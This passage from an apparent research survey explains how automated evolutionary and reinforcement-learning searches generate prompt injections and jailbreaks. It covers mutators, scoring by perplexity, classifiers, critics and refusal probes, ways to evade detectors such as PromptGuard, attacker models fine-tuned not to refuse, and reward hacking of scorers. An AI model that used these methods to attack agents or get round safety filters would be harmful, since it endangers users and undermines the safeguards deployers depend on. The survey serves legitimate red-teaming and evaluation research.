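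In *AutoDojo*, the mutator normally builds on existing candidates if any has succeeded at least once. It may try something unrelated only if every score is zero. A separate rule forces a change of strategy when repeated work on the same candidate has stalled. Limiting exploration makes sense with only six iterations, because each unguided attempt would use a sixth of the budget. A search with hundreds of candidates has room to set aside a fixed share for exploration.

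A language model can also make crossover less haphazard. REPRO selects two or three successful parents and asks the model to identify each one's strengths and then write candidates that combine them. Without crossover, REPRO's success rate on the same 50 requests dropped from 100% to 90% with GPT-4o mini and from 98% to 90% with Llama 3.3 70B. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not compare this guided crossover with blind crossover, so the result supports combining parents but doesn't show how much the model's analysis of them adds.

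### Choosing a rewriting strategy as a bandit problem

Before rewriting a candidate, a mutator has to choose a general strategy, such as changing the format or the pretext. This resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown odds. Playing only the best machine so far risks missing a better one, but trying another machine costs money. Each rewriting strategy corresponds to a machine, and a new candidate that does well corresponds to a win.

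REPRO began with 37 strategies written by hand. Its language model can add a new one when the failure analysis recommends something that the library lacks, and the library has since grown to 58. To choose among them, REPRO gives each strategy a weight:

*w* = 0.4 *p*(1 + *c*) + 0.4 *r* + 0.2 √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *p* is the strategy's estimated success rate, *c* is the average score of its past candidates, and *r* measures how many keywords the strategy shares with the latest failure analysis. *N* counts all trials so far, and *n* counts this strategy's trials. The last term favours strategies with few trials.

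Suppose changing the format has succeeded in 8 of 20 trials and changing the pretext in 0 of 2. REPRO starts every strategy with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the estimated success rates are 9/22, or 41%, and 1/4, or 25%. If *c* is zero and *r* is the same for both, the remaining terms give weights of 0.24 for format and 0.35 for pretext. Pretext gets the higher weight despite its two failures because two trials are not much evidence. After eight more failures, its weight falls to 0.15, below format's, which is now 0.25.

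Alotaibi and Ahmed call this a hybrid form of Thompson sampling, although the resemblance is loose. For each strategy, standard Thompson sampling draws a random success rate from the range the evidence allows, then picks the strategy with the highest draw. REPRO uses the average estimate in each strategy's weight, then picks a strategy at random, favoring those with higher weights. The mathematical guarantees for Thompson sampling also assume that each strategy's chance of success stays constant. In a trigger search it shifts, because a strategy that helped a weak parent may do nothing for a strong one.

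When Alotaibi and Ahmed replaced this method with a uniformly random choice, the success rate fell from 100% to 88% with GPT-4o mini and from 98% to 90% with Llama 3.3 70B. These are losses of six and four requests out of 50. They ran each version of the system only once, and none of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They estimate that a reliable test would need 93 to 140 requests. The benefit is also limited to difficult requests. In REPRO's query records for 211 requests, the median was 24 queries, the size of the initial population, so more than half of the searches ended before any strategy selection.

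### Why a language model makes useful proposals

A mutator is in effect a probability distribution over possible next candidates, given the goal, the parents and the feedback. Random character edits spread the probability evenly over all the small changes to a parent, nearly all of which are useless. A language model concentrates it on fluent texts that are relevant to the goal. It can also make much larger changes in one step. Translating the calendar note into Spanish changes almost every word but keeps the request intact, whereas random word edits would have to pass through many garbled mixtures to get there. Coherent text matters especially in attacks on agents, which have to extract the right function and arguments from the trigger, and a perplexity filter is less likely to flag it.

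Language models can also produce many existing tactics. Nasr and colleagues report that their search tried various encodings and languages, formats from JSON to poems, and disguises such as fake system logs, without specific prompting or human guidance. Qiao and colleagues supply tactics explicitly by having a language model base the first plans on published attack patterns. They say the search would otherwise use its first several generations to rediscover basic attacks.

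The evidence that mutators learn much from failed attempts is weaker. In the PIGuard test, the ASR of *AutoDojo* was 26.0% after two iterations, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Most of the successes therefore came from the starting triggers, the model's existing knowledge and one or two rounds of feedback. The short searches of Nasr and colleagues and the 24-query median for REPRO also suggest that most successes needed little feedback. Feedback probably matters more in the minority of hard cases, such as the travel tasks in *AutoDojo*, where most of the gains came after the sixth iteration.

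If prior knowledge does much of the work, the choice of model should matter, and Hofer and colleagues did find that more capable attacker models write more effective injections. The differences can be small among strong models, though. Against PIGuard, *AutoDojo* reached 28.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the mutator, 26.2% with DeepSeek v4 Flash and 24.9% with DeepSeek v4 Pro. (The comparison with reinforcement learning includes a test with a much smaller mutator.)

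### Repetition, refusal and novelty

The same concentration of probability that makes the proposals fluent also makes them repetitive. A mutator given successful parents tends to imitate them, and a search that selects only for success can end up with what Qiao and colleagues call "fifty variants of the same trick". To detect this, REPRO converts each prompt into a numerical representation of its meaning and measures the average distance between prompts. When the distance becomes small, it generates more offspring and mutates more aggressively. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that this measure misses repetition when prompts differ in subject but share a structure. They therefore also supply 15 templates with different lengths and layouts, which REPRO uses for a quarter of the new candidates when it restarts a stalled search.

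The mutator may also refuse to write triggers, since doing so resembles behaviour that safety training discourages. Hofer and colleagues observed such refusals in safety-tuned attacker models. Qiao and colleagues avoided them by using a version of Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned to suppress refusals, and used the same model in the earlier attacks that needed an attacker model. If the mutator refuses partway through a test of a defence and the evaluator records a failed attack, the target looks more secure than it is.

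Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature and the internet. They describe this as an impression "at a glance", not a systematic comparison. In REPRO, the language model wrote 21 of the 58 strategies in the library, but Alotaibi and Ahmed did not examine whether any of these were new to the field.

This lack of novelty may be due as much to the searches as to the models. If a familiar disguise works on the thirteenth query, the search ends without any pressure on the mutator to produce a new one. Hard cases would be a better place to look for new tactics, because the familiar ones have already failed there.

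## How candidates are scored: success checks, perplexity, classifiers and critic models

After the mutator generates new candidates, the search must rank them by how close they came to working. The obvious score is the check that decides whether an attack succeeded, such as AgentDojo's program functions. This check is usually the most reliable score available, but it does little to guide the search.

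### Success checks

Suppose each new calendar note has a 0.002 chance of getting "marmalade" into the summary. If all failures score zero, the search samples blindly and needs an average of 1/0.002 = 500 queries to find its first success. With a budget of 800 queries, it has a 20% chance of finding nothing. An attacker who needs only one working trigger therefore gets no useful information from the success check until the search ends.

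A graded score helps when the search can reach success in stages. Suppose the assistant has to notice the note, treat it as relevant to the summary and then use the word, and a new candidate has a one-in-eight chance of passing each stage. The chance of passing all three at once is 1/512, so success takes 512 queries on average. If the score rises with each stage, the search can keep its progress and needs an average of only 8 queries per stage, or 24 in all. Real attacks don't divide so neatly, since a change that helps with the last stage may undo the first, but the difference still explains why Nasr and colleagues consider a search with only a binary score essentially random.

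The attacker must also be able to observe the outcome. Someone who tricks an agent into emailing them will see the message arrive, but they won't see a new entry in a stranger's calendar. *Learning to Inject* adds an optional second check of whether the agent also completed its user's task. The paper notes that this assumes more access, which is realistic mainly for attackers who run their own copy of the agent and developers who test their own product.

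### Two uses of perplexity

Perplexity converts a model's token probabilities into a graded score. For a text *y* of *n* tokens that follows an input *x*,

PPL(*y* | *x*) = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over all *n* tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. A perplexity of 1 means that it was certain.

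To measure progress towards the goal, the attacker takes the desired output as *y* and the input containing the trigger as *x*, and uses the target model to compute the probability of each token in *y* given *x*. Suppose "marmalade" is three tokens, to which the assistant assigns probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8. The perplexity is then about 14. If a new wording of the note raises the first probability to 0.01, the perplexity falls to about 6. The attacker needs access to the target's token probabilities to measure this.

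The same formula can measure how natural the trigger looks, with the trigger as *y*. Any language model can compute this without querying the target. A low value helps a trigger get past filters that block strange text, but it does not indicate whether the trigger works. A natural sentence such as "Please bring a pen" has no effect, and GCG's suffixes can be effective even though they look like gibberish. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, tested their jailbreak system TriageFuzz against a perplexity filter. Its ASR fell by less than three percentage points, and they attribute the small drop to the coherent, natural wording of its prompts.

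In their reinforcement-learning attacks, Nasr and colleagues used the target's perplexity on the desired output. Against StruQ, a defence that trains a model to resist injected instructions, this was the whole score, and the desired output was a fixed phrase. Data Sentinel, another defence, checks an input by asking a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring that input. Here the attack had to redirect the main model without disturbing the repetition, so the score combined perplexity on the desired output with 1.5 times the second model's perplexity on the key. (A search can also keep such measures separate and retain every candidate that no other beats on all of them, a method known as Pareto selection.)

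In their evolutionary search, however, Nasr and colleagues found log-probability "not useful", although perplexity is computed from it by averaging and exponentiation. They don't explain why, but the attacks had different goals. A fixed phrase at the start of an answer has a well-defined probability, whereas an AgentDojo attack needs a tool call, which may come several steps after the agent reads the trigger and after reasoning that it could word in many ways. The probability of one exact string at one position is then a poor guide to whether the attack will succeed. *Learning to Inject* similarly notes that jailbreak methods that raise the probability of an agreeable opening don't necessarily make an agent more likely to make the tool call the attacker wants.

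Reinforcement learning uses differences in score directly to update the attacker model's weights, but in evolutionary search, a rise in log-probability from −14.2 to −13.9 doesn't show the mutator what to rewrite.

### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier reads the target's response and estimates whether it belongs to a category such as "harmful". The attacker needs only the response and a classifier to run on it. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the classifier in an evolutionary search for jailbreaks. It made three yes-or-no judgements about each response, which the search combined into one score:

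| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 |
| No refusal, but neither harmful nor relevant | 0.1 |
| Relevant but not harmful | 0.3 |
| Harmful but not relevant | 0.7 |
| Harmful and relevant | 1 |

These levels give the search intermediate stages, but the researcher has to choose the numbers, which affect which triggers the search keeps. A relevant but harmless answer earns 0.3 here, so the search will keep triggers that produce such answers wherever it has found nothing better.

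Some defences use a classifier to detect suspicious input, and its confidence can serve as a score. If the confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.70, the search has made progress even though the detector still blocks the note. A commercial product may not reveal this number, but an attacker can run a public detector such as PromptGuard privately. The score measures only evasion, so a note can pass the detector without influencing the agent. This happened when *AutoDojo* gave its mutator PIGuard's scores.

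### Critic ratings and written feedback

A critic is more flexible than a classifier because it needs no training for each goal. The attacker describes the goal in a prompt, and the critic scores how close the response, including any tool calls, came to that goal.

The mutator also needs the target's output, because equal ratings can have different causes. Two calendar notes might both score 3, one because the assistant overlooked it and the other because the assistant recognised the instruction and rejected it. The first note should become more prominent and the second less so, but the scores alone don't distinguish the two cases.

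All this depends on access to the target's response. When *Learning to Inject* rebuilt the search, it withheld that response from the critic, which had to rate triggers by predicting their effects.

Language models can also be poor at giving absolute ratings. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reports a test in which a Qwen model rated, from 1 to 100, its confidence that an image contained a dog. Most of its answers were 0, 5 or 95, which gave an attacker no useful signal. When the model was asked which of two images was less likely to contain a dog, its answers matched its internal probabilities often enough to guide the optimisation. This is only indirect evidence about trigger searches, where a critic rates another model's text. But if a critic gives nearly every failure a 2 out of 10, its scores are hardly more useful than a binary check.

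### Comparison with the best candidate so far

AutoInject, the reinforcement-learning attack in *Learning to Inject*, uses comparisons to deal with rare successes. It generates eight candidates at a time and learns from the differences between their rewards. If each candidate had a 0.002 chance of success, all eight would fail in 98% of batches. A binary reward would then be the same for all eight, leaving no differences to learn from.

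AutoInject therefore asks a feedback model, usually GPT-4o mini, to compare each new suffix *x* with the best one so far, *x*\*. The feedback model receives the attacker's goal *g*, the context *c* of the user's task and both suffixes. It first analyses them, then ends with the label 1 if the new suffix seems more effective and 0 if not. The preference score comes from the probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₀ that the feedback model assigns to these labels:

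*r*_pref = P(*x* ≻ *x*\* | *g*, *c*) = *p*₁ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁)

If label 1 has probability 0.6 and label 0 has probability 0.2, the score is 0.75. Two suffixes can therefore get different scores even when both have failed. The attacker needs token probabilities from the feedback model, which they can choose freely, but not from the target.

The full reward is

*R* = 0.7 *r*_sec + 0.3 *r*_util + γ *r*_pref,

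where *r*_sec measures the success of the injection and *r*_util the completion of the user's task. The weight γ is 0.8 for the first tenth of the query budget, then falls in steps to 0.1 for the second half.

Early in the search, a suffix's preference score can affect its total more than whether it succeeds. A failed suffix that leaves the user's task intact and has a preference score of 0.9 gets 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.02. A successful suffix that disrupts the user's task and has a preference score of 0.3 gets only 0.94. In the second half of the budget, the failed suffix would get 0.39 and the successful one 0.73.

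The feedback model doesn't receive the target's response, so the preference score is a prediction based on the wording of the two suffixes. If the model mispredicts what influences the target, it will steer the search in the wrong direction until real successes correct it. The comparison does seem to help, since removing it lowered AutoInject's ASR, particularly against the harder of two targets.

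Preference scores would be hard to use in an evolutionary database. A score of 0.7 against a weak early reference indicates a weaker candidate than 0.7 against a strong later one, so the database could not rank candidates from different iterations by score without first comparing them all against a common reference.

### Surrogate scores

A surrogate score comes from a model that the attacker runs privately in place of the target. TriageFuzz uses LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open model whose internal states the attacker can read. Chen and colleagues fed it harmful and benign requests, recorded its internal state *h* at the last token in a middle layer, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups. For a new prompt *x*, the probe calculates

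*s*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*))),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A value near 1 means that the surrogate's internal state resembles its state on requests that tend to provoke refusals.

The search then divides its next mutations among the failed candidates. Candidate *i* receives a share of

exp(−*s*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−*s*ⱼ/τ),

and a smaller τ favours the best candidates more strongly. With τ at 0.3, ten mutations to distribute and three candidates that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the candidates receive one, two and seven mutations. TriageFuzz still sends every new variant to the target, so the probe doesn't save queries by screening out weak candidates. It determines which failures the search will develop further.

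This works only if similar prompts score as objectionable on both the surrogate and the target. Chen and colleagues compared probe scores across several open models and found rank correlations that often approached 0.90, but the test mixed harmful and benign prompts, which inflates the correlation. If two models separated equally large groups perfectly but ranked the prompts within each group at random, the correlation would still be 0.75. With equal groups and perfect separation, 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 within each group. The ranking within the harmful group matters more to an attacker, who has to choose among many versions of one harmful request.

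Within 25 queries per request, TriageFuzz reached an attack success rate of 84% against GPT-4o, compared with 61.5% for PAIR, the best of the three other attacks tested. It is unclear how much the probe contributed, because the ablation removed only a different part of the method, which uses the surrogate to find the words most responsible for a refusal and concentrates the rewriting on them.

A refusal probe would also need retraining for indirect prompt injection. The word "marmalade" would not make a model refuse, and the calendar note usually fails because the assistant ignores it. The retrained probe would have to distinguish instructions that the model follows from those it treats as data.

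The access requirements and main weaknesses of these scores are as follows:

| Score | What the attacker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success check | A view of the outcome | No direction before the first success |
| Perplexity of the desired output | The target's token probabilities | Works poorly for actions that take several steps |
| Perplexity of the trigger | Any language model that gives probabilities | No information about the trigger's effect |
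| Detector confidence | The defence's score, or a copy of the detector | Measures only evasion |
| Classifier score | The target's response and a classifier | Mistakes on unusual responses |
| Critic rating and feedback | The target's response and a language model | Coarse, noisy ratings |
| Pairwise preference | A feedback model that gives probabilities | Predicts the effect from the wording |
| Refusal probe | The internal states of an open model | Measures the surrogate instead of the target |

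### Errors in judging responses

The least compute-intensive way to classify a response is to look for phrases such as "I cannot". *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used this method to score candidates in an evolutionary search. A manual check of 50 responses found that the program had misclassified about 12%, mostly by counting evasive answers as refusals. These errors hurt the search because evasive answers may come from prompts that nearly worked.

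That study's score also had a middle level, 0.4, for ambiguous responses. Every strategy tried on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up at this level, and none scored higher in 30 generations. Mitra suggests that the model's soft refusals gave the search no direction, but the coarse score is at least as likely an explanation. Evasive answers can differ greatly in how much of the request they fulfil, and a critic model might have detected differences that phrase matching missed.

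The absence of a refusal is also weak evidence of harm. The first version of Mitra's Gemma study counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success. The revised version, from November 2026, also requires the judge to label the response harmful, which lowers the success rates for the four model generations from 34–69% to 12–34%. For copyright requests, the rate fell from 100% in every generation to between 16% and 34%. Counting non-refusals overstates success even more, by a factor of 6 to 16, for triggers evolved against one generation and tried on another.

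Even the stricter rates depend on the judge. Mitra had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, review 52 of the highest-scoring responses. It confirmed 34 of the 46 that the smaller judge had labelled harmful, or 74%, but only 5 of 10 in the copyright category. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15 for the harmful label. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases have the same label, as they did here, so the 74% is probably more informative.

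*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from five kinds of attack on four open models. On a balanced sample, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because, to save labour, the researchers labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already called harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The result therefore shows how poorly judges handle doubtful cases, which a search produces in large numbers.

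A judge's small error rate adds up over many queries, just as a small chance of success does. If a judge mistakes one harmless response in a thousand for a harmful one, a search against a target that never produces a harmful response will still report a success in 55% of runs of 800 queries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge errors inflate the reported success rate in this way for Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and picks the response that a judge rates most harmful.

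Random errors distort selection too. If eight equally good notes receive ratings with a typical random error of one point, the highest rating will be 1.4 points too high on average. The search then keeps an overrated note as its elite and rejects better notes that were rated accurately.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the search raises the score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Unlike random scoring errors, it systematically favours certain kinds of trigger. Nasr and colleagues observed it in their reinforcement-learning attack on StruQ. The score depended on how likely the target was to output a certain phrase, which the attacker could include in the input. The attack learned to repeat the phrase many times. This raised the score because language models tend to continue repeated patterns, but it did not reveal a weakness specific to StruQ.

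The marmalade example has the same problem. If a note contains the word forty times, the assistant might report that "the description repeats the word marmalade". A simple text search would find the word in this summary and record a success, even though the assistant only described the note accurately. A check for a new calendar entry is much less likely to record this kind of false success.

Critics and classifiers can also be exploited because they are language models or similar systems themselves, and Nasr and colleagues warn that they are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. An evolutionary search can find these weaknesses without being designed to, as with the critic that overrated long discussions of the hidden request.

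### Confirming that an attack worked

The most direct remedy is to decide success with a check that the search does not optimise. AgentDojo does this with program functions, but jailbreak researchers usually have to rely on a second judge. TriageFuzz, for example, selects candidates with its probe and uses a separate safety classifier, MD-Judge, to decide whether an attack succeeded. This prevents the search from adapting to MD-Judge's ratings, but the search still stops at the first response that MD-Judge counts as a success, so false positives can accumulate.

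Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on an automatic judge, but argue that the comparison between attacks is still sound because the same judge assessed all of them. That would follow if the judge's errors affected every attack equally, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the accuracy of judges varies with the attack and the target. The paper recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of apparent successes that humans confirm. An ASR of 60% with a precision of 70% becomes 42%. The precision has to be measured on responses to the same attack, and the correction does not account for successes that the judge missed.

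Repeated trials reduce random error. Running a winning trigger ten more times shows whether it works regularly or succeeded once by luck, and repeating the whole search shows how much the result depends on chance. In Mitra's three searches against Gemma 4, the success rates for copyright requests were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%, so any single run would have been misleading. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several responses that the judge considers harmful for each request. If half of such verdicts are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that five are all wrong is about 3%. But a judge that misreads one response to a request is likely to misread similar ones, so the real chance is higher.

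Repetition cannot correct a consistent bias, which is one reason to have people read the results. Nasr and colleagues manually checked all their attacks to make sure none exploited a weakness in the scoring. Manual review is manageable when each scenario yields at most one winning trigger, but reviewing only the apparent successes won't reveal any that the scoring missed.

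## How the database keeps and reuses elites

Once the candidates have been scored, the search needs a rule for selecting which ones to develop further. Always rewriting the highest scorer can miss a better trigger. Suppose the best calendar note so far poses as a request from the organiser and scores 6, while another presents the word "marmalade" as a formatting custom and scores 4. If requests of that kind never get beyond 7, and the formatting custom could reach 10 after a few changes, a search that only rewrites its best candidate will never reach the 10. Keeping many alternatives, however, leaves fewer queries for each. If 100 queries are spread evenly over ten pretexts, each gets ten, and a pretext that needs twenty to succeed will fail.

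Evolutionary computation calls the two activities exploitation and exploration, and selection rules differ mainly in how they divide the queries between them.

### Top-k selection, beam search and tree search

Top-k selection keeps the *k* highest-scoring candidates found so far and drops the rest. Raising *k* can add little variety, because the ten best notes are often rewrites of the same note. Critic ratings are also noisy, so a mediocre note that once received a lucky 8 stays on the list and keeps producing offspring until *k* others have beaten it.

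In each round, beam search turns each of *k* candidates into *b* offspring, scores them all, and keeps only the best *k* offspring for the next round. With a beam width of *k* = 10 and *b* = 4, a round uses 40 queries, so a budget of 800 queries allows 20 rounds. Parents do not compete with their offspring in this strict form, so a lucky score lasts for only one round, but the search can also lose a parent that was better than all of its offspring. TAP, a 2023 jailbreak attack that branches and prunes, is close to a beam search.

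Tree search records which candidate descends from which, so it can return to a branch that it left long ago. Nasr and colleagues list UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) among the selection rules available to an attacker. At every fork, UCT follows the branch *i* with the highest value of

*U*ᵢ = *x̄*ᵢ + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*ᵢ),

where *x̄*ᵢ is the average score in that branch on a scale from 0 to 1, *n*ᵢ is the number of queries spent on it, *N* is the number spent on all branches at the fork, and *c* is a constant that the attacker chooses. When the search reaches the end of a branch, it mutates the candidate there, tests the result and updates the averages of all its ancestors.

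Suppose the search has used 30 queries on organiser requests, which average 0.6, and 10 on formatting customs, which average 0.4. With *c* at 0.5, their values are 0.78 and 0.70, so the search continues with organiser requests. With *c* at 1, the values are 0.95 and 1.01, so it switches to formatting customs.

A branch's average score may be a poor guide for an attacker who needs only one success. A branch with ten notes that all score 5 has a higher average than a branch with nine notes that score 1 and a single note that scores 9, but the second branch is probably closer to a working trigger. An attacker can use each branch's best score instead, but a rating that is high by luck then has more influence.

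### MAP-Elites

All these rules compare every candidate with every other. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015, lets a candidate compete only against others of its own kind. The user first chooses a descriptor function *d*, which assigns each trigger *t* a list of properties, for example its length and how varied its wording is. Dividing each property into ranges produces a grid, and each combination of ranges is a cell. One step of the algorithm then looks like this, with *s* as the score:

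```
t      = the elite of a randomly chosen occupied cell
t_new  = mutator(t)
cell   = the cell that contains d(t_new)
if cell is empty or s(t_new) > s(elite of cell):
    t_new becomes the elite of cell
```

The database stores a candidate if its cell is empty, even if the trigger had no effect, or if it scores higher than the cell's current occupant. A weak note can therefore survive if no better one falls in the same cell, as the long note D did in the marmalade example, and its offspring may fall in a different cell. Researchers call such intermediate candidates stepping stones.

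In the standard algorithm, every occupied cell has the same chance of supplying the parent. With nine elites, the best one gets a ninth of the rewrites, however much higher it scores than the others. This suits a search for a good trigger in every cell, but it slows a search for a single good trigger. Nasr and colleagues instead show the mutator a mixture of elites and random past candidates.

The replacement rule also works only when candidates' scores differ. In the experiment by Mitra in which every strategy on Claude 3.5 Sonnet peaked at 0.4, each cell permanently kept the first candidate to reach that score, since later candidates could only tie with it.

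### Islands and migration

The database also separates candidates into islands. Each island has its own population and, in this attack, its own grid, so a strong candidate on one island cannot displace a candidate on another. The search occasionally copies candidates between islands, which is called migration. Frequent migration soon fills every island with the same candidates, while without migration the islands are independent searches that share a budget.

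Splitting the budget across several short searches can work better than running one long search when searches tend to get stuck. If a short search succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of five independent short searches succeeds 67% of the time. A single search five times as long is better only if it succeeds more often than that. This may happen on hard targets, where a short search might never get far enough to succeed.

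The reimplementation in *Learning to Inject* uses a small database of five islands, each with a 3 × 3 grid, so it holds at most 45 elites. The budget of 260 queries allows about 32 batches of eight candidates. If the islands take equal turns, each receives about 52 candidates for its nine cells, or about six per cell.

Another attack on AgentDojo cases runs directly on OpenEvolve with 200 queries per case. It uses two islands and divides each of two properties into five ranges, which makes 25 cells per island and 50 in all, so the average cell receives four candidates. The program takes most parents from the best candidates (exploitation is set to 70% and exploration to 20%), and it adds five top candidates and five dissimilar ones to the mutator's prompt as inspiration. Every ten generations, a tenth of the population migrates between islands.

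### Descriptors and the meaning of diversity

A grid preserves only the differences that its descriptors measure. Nasr and colleagues use length and diversity, and *Learning to Inject* interprets diversity as lexical diversity, or how varied the words are. Two 150-character notes with similarly varied wording share a cell even if one is a polite request and the other imitates a system message, so only one can remain an elite. The same polite request with and without 200 characters of padding can occupy two cells. An attacker looking for a new pretext wants nearly the opposite. The advantage of these descriptors is that a program can compute both instantly without judging what a note means.

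*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first to apply MAP-Elites to jailbreaks, and it uses more informative descriptors of the attack. Its grid has one dimension for the category of harm and one for the style of persuasion, such as role play or an appeal to authority. Each dimension has ten values, which gives 100 cells. The system also changes the order of the steps. It picks a parent at random, then picks a different cell as the destination, favoring cells with low scores, and has the mutator rewrite the parent to fit that cell.

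Choosing the destination cell in advance removes the need for a classifier to sort the finished prompts and prevents the mutator from neglecting whole categories. However, the mutator may miss the requested category, leaving the prompt in the wrong cell. Samvelyan and colleagues also discard offspring whose wording is too close to the parent's. A judge model compares the target's responses to the new prompt and the current elite several times, in both orders, and the majority decision determines which prompt is kept. This avoids a problem with fixed scales, where two prompts that both score 10 cannot displace each other.

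Mitra describes candidates by strategy, encoding (such as a simple letter substitution) and length, with six values each, which gives a grid of 216 cells. The search builds its prompts from a chosen strategy and encoding, so both labels are known from the start. Across all the models, the searches filled 36 cells. An empty cell accepts any candidate, even one that the target refused, so the other 180 combinations were apparently never tried. Mitra interprets the levelling-off after about 20 generations as convergence, but it may only mean that the mutations stopped reaching new cells. Some cells may also be impossible to fill, because the strategy and encoding largely determine prompt length.

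| Search | What separates candidates | Places for elites | Candidates tested | Tests per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Inject*, evolutionary baseline | Island, length, lexical diversity | 45 | 260 | 6 |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Category of harm, style | 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Mitra | Strategy, encoding, length | 216 | 900 | 4 |
| Qiao and colleagues | Category of harm, distance between descriptions | 90 | 450 | 5 |

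With four to six tests per place in the grid, most elites have competed against very few other triggers. For the same number of tests, a finer grid would preserve more kinds of trigger but improve each one less.

### Novelty search with local competition

Tactics blend into one another, so they fit fixed categories less well than harms do. Qiao and colleagues therefore divide their archive only by category of harm. Within each of the six categories, they use novelty search with local competition, a method that Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2011 to evolve virtual creatures.

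Their system converts the description of each conversation plan into an embedding *e*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The novelty of a plan *t* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours in the same category:

novelty(*t*) = (1/*k*) Σⱼ ‖*e*(*t*) − *e*(*t*ⱼ)‖

The plan also gets a rank for its performance against those same neighbours. It enters the archive unless an existing member beats it on both novelty and local rank. When a category exceeds 15 members, the archive drops the one with the worst combination of novelty and local rank.

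For calendar notes, the rule would admit a note that scores only 5 if its nearest neighbours are quite different from it and score 2, 3 and 4. It would probably reject a note that scores 7 but closely copies three notes that score 8. Top-k selection would reject the first note and admit the second.

After five generations against GPT-4o, the archive held 39 plans, between 4 and 10 per category. No category was full, so the admission rule determined what the archive kept. The rule's weak point is the embedding, because the system counts two descriptions of the same trick as different plans if they use different vocabulary.

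### Speciation

Speciation also groups candidates by similarity, but it forms the groups during the search and then restricts which candidates can be combined to produce new ones. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), each species has a leader, its highest-scoring member. A new prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the leader. Otherwise it goes to a reserve pool, where similar prompts can form a new species. The distance between two prompts depends 70% on their meaning and 30% on how a moderation system rated the responses. If a species has supplied parents for several generations without improving, the search freezes it and stops making queries for it.

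Such groups depend heavily on the measure of similarity and on the rule for joining. In a follow-up, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) also tested density-based grouping, in which a prompt can join a group if it is close to any prompt in a dense part of the group, instead of to the leader. This can link dissimilar prompts through a chain of similar ones. For example, a prompt about meeting etiquette may resemble one about breakfast meetings, which resembles one about marmalade recipes, so all three end up in one species.

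They sorted 3,139 prompts from earlier runs using both rules, each with two measures of similarity. When density-based grouping used distances between embeddings, it put 1.7% of the grouped prompts in a species whose main topic differed from their own. When it used a model that judged whether two prompts implied each other, the share was 80.6%, and nearly all the grouped prompts were in a single species.

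### Pareto selection over several scores

Sometimes a candidate has more than one score, as when a calendar note might need to both influence the assistant and get past a detector. Candidate *a* dominates candidate *b* if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose three notes have critic ratings of 8, 5 and 4, and detector confidences, where lower is better, of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. The second note dominates the third, but neither of the first two dominates the other, so Pareto selection keeps both without deciding how to weigh evasion against influence.

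The usual algorithm, NSGA-II, sorts candidates into fronts. The first front contains all undominated candidates, the second contains those that are undominated once the first front is removed, and so on. The algorithm then fills the next generation front by front. When only part of a front fits, it prefers candidates whose scores differ most from those of their neighbours.

Qiao and colleagues rank plans by success rate and by the worst response each plan drew from the target. A plan that always fails but once got partial compliance therefore ranks above one that the target always refused. The second criterion matters because each plan gets only three trials, so its success rate can take only four values, and many plans tie at zero.

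*Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares candidates on attack success and the perplexity of the target's response, on the view that a fluent response shows that the target processed the disguised request properly. Half the time, it chooses parents from the candidates with the highest attack success, ignoring perplexity. This keeps the search from concentrating too much on failed attacks that draw fluent responses, which can be undominated simply because no other candidate's response is more fluent. The other half of the time, it draws two candidates and takes the one that dominates the other. It then sorts parents and offspring into fronts to reduce them to a population of ten.

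Selection weakens as the number of scores grows. Among ten candidates with unrelated scores, about three are undominated on average when there are two scores, and about five when there are three. With many scores, almost every candidate survives, which leaves little basis for preferring any of them.

### Tests of whether the archive matters

Nasr and colleagues give no figures for the occasional advantage they saw in islands with MAP-Elites. Some numbers come from *Learning to Inject*, which ran several searches on AgentDojo's 144 banking cases with GPT-5 Nano as the agent's model and 260 queries per case:

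| Search | What it keeps | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Islands with MAP-Elites | Up to 45 elites | 13.9% |
| Random edits to 30% of the tokens | The single best suffix | 16.0% |
| Sampling from a small language model without training | The best suffix, chosen after sampling | 17.4% |

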